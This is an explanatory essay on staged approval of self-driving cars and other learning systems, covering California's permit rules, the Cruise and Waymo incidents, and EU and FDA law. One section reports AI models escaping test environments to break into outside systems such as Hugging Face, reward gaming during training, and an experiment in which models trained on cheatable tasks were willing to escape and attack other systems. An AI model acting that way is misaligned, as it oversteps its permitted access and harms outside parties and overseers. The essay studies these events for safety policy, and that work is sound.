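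The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. If a car drives 50,000 miles without seriously injuring anyone, the upper bound on its crash rate is still 60 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmarks for the three cities in the earlier Waymo table were between 0.15 and 0.23, so the car could be about 260 to 400 times as dangerous as human drivers. The requirement will catch a car that often runs red lights, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rarer dangers.

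California regulates autonomous trucks more strictly than most of the country. *FreightWaves' Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* quotes the lawyer Ariel Wolf, who describes the state's approach as "crawl, walk, run" and contrasts it with the dominant approach in at least 26 other states. The Teamsters union thinks the state isn't strict enough. It sued to have the rules repealed days before the DMV issued its first permits for testing driverless trucks, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

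California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that require a new application, including a different level of automation, new types of road, new areas, different hours and another model of car. Most manufacturers must also drive another 25,000 test miles and update their safety case. Software updates are not on the list. A company could apparently retrain its cars' entire driving policy without applying again, as long as the update adds no undisclosed functions, but would need approval to extend its operating hours even slightly.

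Another gap is that raising a car's top speed needs approval only if the increase is more than 15 mph. A car with a permit for 30 mph could go up to 45 mph without a new application, and at 45 mph it has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph.

Manufacturers used to report disengagements, which are times when the automated system switched off or a person took over. The new rules instead require reports of system failures that affect driving, partly to avoid large numbers of reports on routine cases, as California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains. They also require reports of hard braking and of vehicles that get stuck. This is probably an improvement, because a company can reduce its disengagements by telling safety drivers to intervene less. But a car's misjudgment of a situation may not count as a system failure, since nothing in the car has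 broken.

### Cruise's suspension in 2023

On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had built in pulling over as a safety feature, and it is a sensible response to a minor bump, but it was dangerous here because the software had misidentified the situation.

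On 24 October 2023, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The company could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension sent it back to the first of the state's three stages. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV cited Cruise's conduct as well as the car's driving. It accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and said Cruise had initially shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for the company, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show regulators the full video, but that internet problems had interfered with playback at some meetings. The firm also said employees had not pointed out the dragging.

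A regulator can judge only the evidence it receives, so approving a rollout in stages is a weak safeguard if the company chooses that evidence. California requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise case the car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. A hospital should require a longer recording that includes what happens after an incident, and keep its own copy.

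### How Waymo and Tesla withdrew their onboard staff

Waymo removed its safety drivers one place at a time. It opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and received permission to charge for them in San Francisco in August 2023. By November 2026 it offered them in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). A larger service can have more accidents even as it becomes safer. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per mile is falling.

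Waymo treated freeways as a separate stage and opened them to passengers only in November 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that some cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports, and added freeway service in Austin in September.

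The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco the next day. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state and called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

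Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV called them recurring, which fits better, since Waymo's own recall report in June had described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, as Potter notes. The company's good crash record, discussed in the previous section, is compatible with both descriptions, because a car that enters an empty work zone without hitting anything doesn't appear in crash statistics. But if cars keep doing this, one will eventually enter a zone where someone is working.

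A company can fix the exact situations that caused a recall and still fail in a slightly different one. Before returning to the stage where it had failed, Waymo should have had to show that its cars could handle construction zones they had never encountered, and it would have been wiser not to add another city until the fix had lasted longer. Cars that share software are likely to make the same mistakes, as three did at one site.

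The DMV did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets, where the company provides most of its half a million weekly trips. The April rules let the department reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require staff in the cars again, without suspending the whole permit. A regulator with these options can act earlier than one that can only do nothing or close a business. Waymo must submit data showing that it has fixed the problem before the DMV lifts the restriction.

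Tesla moved faster than Waymo. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without that employee, at first in a few cars while most of the fleet remained supervised. The Los Angeles Times reported that the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's newer Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin. An investigation is not a finding of fault, and there is too little public evidence to judge whether Tesla moved too quickly.

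Cars without onboard staff still have human supervision. In California, the company's remote staff must respond to emergency services within 30 seconds, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars out of any area officials close. A hospital could use the same arrangement, with a button that lets a nurse clear all robots from a ward.

### What a five-hour release cycle can check

Software companies go through similar stages much faster. They test a new version on a fixed set of problems, release it to a small group of users and compare its results with the old version's. If something goes wrong, they restore the old version (a rollback).

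Cursor's five-hour release cycle, described earlier, keeps its training data current. Jackson and colleagues explain that training works best on data from the version being trained, and that with older data the model is more likely to keep pushing a change further after it has stopped helping. If a stage gate held every version back for a month, the developer would have to train on old data or wait.

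Five hours is long enough to find out whether a model still solves the test problems, whether it responds more slowly and whether users immediately reject more of its edits. Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose a coding assistant handles a million requests every five hours, and its developer gives a new version to 1% of users for the first five. If none of their 10,000 requests goes badly wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 300 requests would go badly wrong in the first five hours after the version is released to everyone.

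The tests miss faults that appear only later. If somebody discovers a security hole three months after the model wrote it, the company may have released more than 400 newer versions by then, and some of them may have learned from users who accepted the faulty code. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions for particular organisations. Each would have fewer users, so its rare faults would take longer to appear.

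This trade-off is acceptable for most programmers because they can review the code and undo a bad edit, but it would be a poor one for a system that acts before anyone can check what it does.

Rollback also has limits. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day, but it couldn't take back the advice the withdrawn version had given. A developer who rolls back a learning system also has to deal with the data the faulty version collected. If the hospital's robots spent a week frightening slow walkers out of the way, the recordings from that week will contain many quick trips, and training on them could bring the behaviour back.

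### Incidents during training and testing

The usual stages are based on the assumption that a system can't affect outsiders until its developer releases it. In 2026, several incidents at AI laboratories showed that it can be wrong.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI says it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it hardened its research environments and tested them for weaknesses. It wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back its largest training run until 28 August, after it had put new safety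 requirements in place. The delay also affected Astra, a model that was not involved in the incident but that OpenAI judged capable of serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were undergoing security evaluations with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and that an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident a few days later. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three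 months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It resumed most of this work after adding a program that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. At the end of August, some environments still needed a manual review.

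### Whether training needs its own stage gate

Anthropic had introduced something like a stage gate for training before these incidents. In February 2026, it noticed that a model was gaming its rewards and discarded three days of training, returning to a version saved before the behaviour appeared. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat, and staff had to certify each repaired environment before using it again.

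An experiment by Anthropic supports this approach. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated tests, the model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Faulty training tasks can therefore contribute to dangerous behaviour elsewhere, although Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause.

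A check just before release would have been too late, because the outsiders had already been affected. It might also have missed the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

But the incidents at Anthropic took place during evaluation, so a gate for training alone would have missed them. The company admits that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations by third parties. The condition should apply to any run in which a system could affect something outside, whatever the developer calls it. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. The hospital likewise needs to check that the doors are locked and the lift is disabled before a robot practises at night in an empty wing, because otherwise the wing is not a closed site.

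The two companies seemed to disagree about pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic maintained it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. This is compatible with a stage gate, since the safeguards are the condition and a company should pause if it fails to meet it. The harder problem is that both companies wrote their own conditions and judged for themselves whether they had met them, whereas Waymo has to convince the DMV.

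People can also weaken a review gate by approving things too readily. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Good test results need the same caution as a month without incidents in the corridor. In tests that gave a model the opportunity to attack its surroundings instead of doing its task, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but even zero attempts in 100 tests would leave a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the true rate, and a model may behave differently outside a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

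### How the law approves future changes

Product approval traditionally applies to a finished design. A system that keeps learning would need new approval after every update, or its approval would soon apply to a version that no longer exists. Lawmakers have mostly responded by allowing the initial approval to cover a range of later changes by the developer.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn in use doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider must also describe how it will keep the changed system compliant.

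Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. The invented hospital's robots would have such a loop if slow walkers learned to jump aside and the robots then treated this as proof that driving at them works. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. It also mentions the danger of relying too much on the system, but mentioning this in law does little to keep a supervisor alert.

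The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review.

The Act also has rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale. The provider needs an approved plan and informed consent, and can usually test for up to six months, with one possible extension. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions suit software that ranks job applications but not a robot in a hospital corridor, because the provider could not obtain consent before each of 2,000 encounters a day or reverse a collision.

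A delivery robot is a machine, so the EU's Machinery Regulation matters more for it. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

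The Regulation requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions use self-evolving machine learning. The requirement should not apply to the hospital's robots if they learn how to pass people but have a fixed speed controller and fixed brakes, because their safety functions don't learn. The rule gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep the safety limits out of the learning program's control, which is also good engineering.

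In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer uses the plan's three parts to describe the planned modifications, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but the device must keep its approved intended use. The developer of a robot that only carries linen could write the same kind of plan, even though the robot is not a medical device.

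| Approval | What can change without new approval | What the approval holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| California's deployment permit | Apparently most driving software | Area, road type, hours, vehicle model and, within 15 mph, top speed |
| EU AI Act | Changes that the provider described in the first assessment | Intended purpose and compliance with the Act |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Behaviour whose evolution the manufacturer planned and assessed | The defined task and movement space |
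| FDA change control plan | Modifications listed in the plan, if they pass its tests | Intended use and the method of testing |

### Why learned behaviour is hard to describe in advance

A plan for the hospital might allow the robots to keep 0.6 to 1.2 m from people, wait up to ten seconds for someone to move, and choose which side of a corridor to use. Each setting may be harmless by itself, but some combinations can cause harm. A robot that passes at 0.6 m, hardly ever waits and switches sides often would stay within the plan and still frighten people. With ten such settings and five permitted values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations.

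Listing planned changes is even harder for a neural network, because an update can change behaviour that nobody thought to list. Training on users' heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often, which no plausible list would have included. A vaguer description, such as "the system will become better at responding to users", would permit almost anything.

The limits and the tests are easier to describe than the behaviour. The Machinery Regulation's movement space and the FDA's testing protocol both take this approach. The hospital's plan could require every new version to pass a replay of 10,000 recorded encounters and a week on one robot, with limits on near misses overall and for patients on crutches specifically. It should also require a comparison of each version with the first approved one, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed. These checks would still miss any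 harm that nobody had chosen to measure.

Waymo's cars drove into construction zones on roads where they had permission to drive, so approving the operating conditions beforehand was not enough. California's DMV also needed reports of the incidents and the power to restrict the permit. Checking every new version would be impractical for a regulator when developers update quickly. The rulemaking for California's 2026 regulations lasted from August 2024 to April 2026, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. A company that released a version every five hours could have produced about 2,900 in that time.
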